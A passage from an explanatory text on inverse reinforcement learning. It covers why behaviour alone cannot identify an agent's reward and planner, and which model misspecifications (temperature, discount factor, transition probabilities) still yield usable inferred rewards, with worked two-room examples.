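An agent can be described by a reward R and a *planner* p that turns rewards into policies. The planner contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

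Every reward is compatible with every policy, because for any R some planner produces π from it, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Even a complete record of what the agent would do in every situation therefore rules out no reward.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they prefer the simplest. So the third step asks whether simplicity could pick out the right pair, with simplicity measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits also provides a way to compute the policy, by running the planner on the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But some obviously unhelpful pairs are about as simple as that. For the agent that always pulls lever 1, they include:

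- a perfect maximiser that gets 1 for pulling lever 1 and 0 otherwise;
- a perfect minimiser that gets −1 for pulling lever 1 and 0 otherwise;
- an agent that wants nothing and pulls lever 1 regardless.

More generally, negating the reward and having the planner negate it again produces the same behaviour and barely lengthens the program. We therefore can't use simplicity even to distinguish what an agent wants from what it wants to avoid.

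The last step is that the correct pair is probably more complex than these, because it needs additional information to specify which parts of the policy are mistakes as well as reproduce it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the earlier steps but support this one with informal arguments, so it is the natural one to question.

In a 2019 reply, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that similar reasoning would seem to show that simplicity can't separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe, since one can always move information from one to the other. Yet physicists do separate them. The comparison is helpful, but physicists see the same laws operate from many different initial conditions. A learner would need something similar, such as the same planner acting on many different rewards, and would have to assume that the planner stays the same.

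In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a biased agent's planning across many tasks, and gave it either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that the agent was close to optimal. Learning the planner could infer rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the lost accuracy outweighed the benefit. The experiment doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the known rewards and the near-optimality are assumptions of the kind they argue are necessary.

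Asking the agent what it wants doesn't avoid the problem either. Its answers are also behaviour, and the learner must assume that they are honest and well informed before it can use them. A learner can make such assumptions, as people routinely do about each other, but it should state them because the data won't show when they are false.

### Which wrong models still give usable rewards

Every model of a person is wrong to some degree, so it matters which errors are harmless. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate analysed this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They call a model robust to an error if the reward that the learner infers is always equivalent to the true one despite the error. Equivalence can mean that both rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that both rank all policies in the same order.

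By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust in a way that the assumption of strict optimality is not. The model makes better actions more probable, so a learner that uses it will infer a reward under which the agent's most frequent action in each state is the best one. The inferred reward therefore has the right optimal policies whenever the agent's most frequent actions are optimal, even if the other probabilities don't follow the exponential formula.

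The soft model, which assumes the agent values randomness, is more fragile. Suppose an agent chooses once between two rooms and then stays in the chosen room for ever. Room X has one lever and gives no reward, while room Y has ten identical levers and gives a reward of 0.1 per step. A Boltzmann-rational agent with γ = 0.9 and α = 1 chooses Y with probability 0.711. Under the soft model with τ = 1, choosing among ten levers is worth log 10 = 2.3 to the agent at every step. A learner using this model therefore infers a reward of about −2.2 per step in Y to explain why the agent goes there only 71 per cent of the time. An agent that maximised this inferred reward would go to X.

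Both models are robust to a wrong temperature, even by the stronger standard. The error can change the inferred reward only by a positive scale factor and potential-based shaping, and neither affects the ranking of policies.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. For the soft model, the reason follows from the formula for the compatible rewards. If the true discount factor is γ and the learner assumes γ̂, it may infer any reward of the form

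r̂(s,a) = [τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a)v(s′)] + (γ − γ̂) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a)v(s′)

The part in square brackets fits the agent's behaviour under the true discount factor. The rest is a false bonus for reaching states where v is high. The bonus can be arbitrarily large because the behaviour doesn't determine v. Suppose the soft agent in the two rooms has γ = 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.89. With v(A) = 200 and v(B) = 0, the inferred reward reproduces the behaviour exactly at 0.89. At 0.9, the same reward includes a false bonus of 2 for each arrival in A, which is enough to make it optimal to always pull lever 2.

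Xu and colleagues' shorter horizon avoids this danger only because they also plan with the shorter horizon, in the same environment. Wrong transition probabilities P̂ have the same effect as a wrong discount factor. The false bonus in this case is γ Σ_s′ [P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)]v(s′), which is the sampling error from the start of the section, except that nothing now limits v. In a 2024 follow-up, Skalse and Abate showed that even very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

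The danger depends on what else the learner assumes. If the reward is known to depend only on the room, the behaviour determines v up to a constant. Assuming 0.89 instead of 0.9 then changes the inferred difference between the rooms only from 1 to 1.01.
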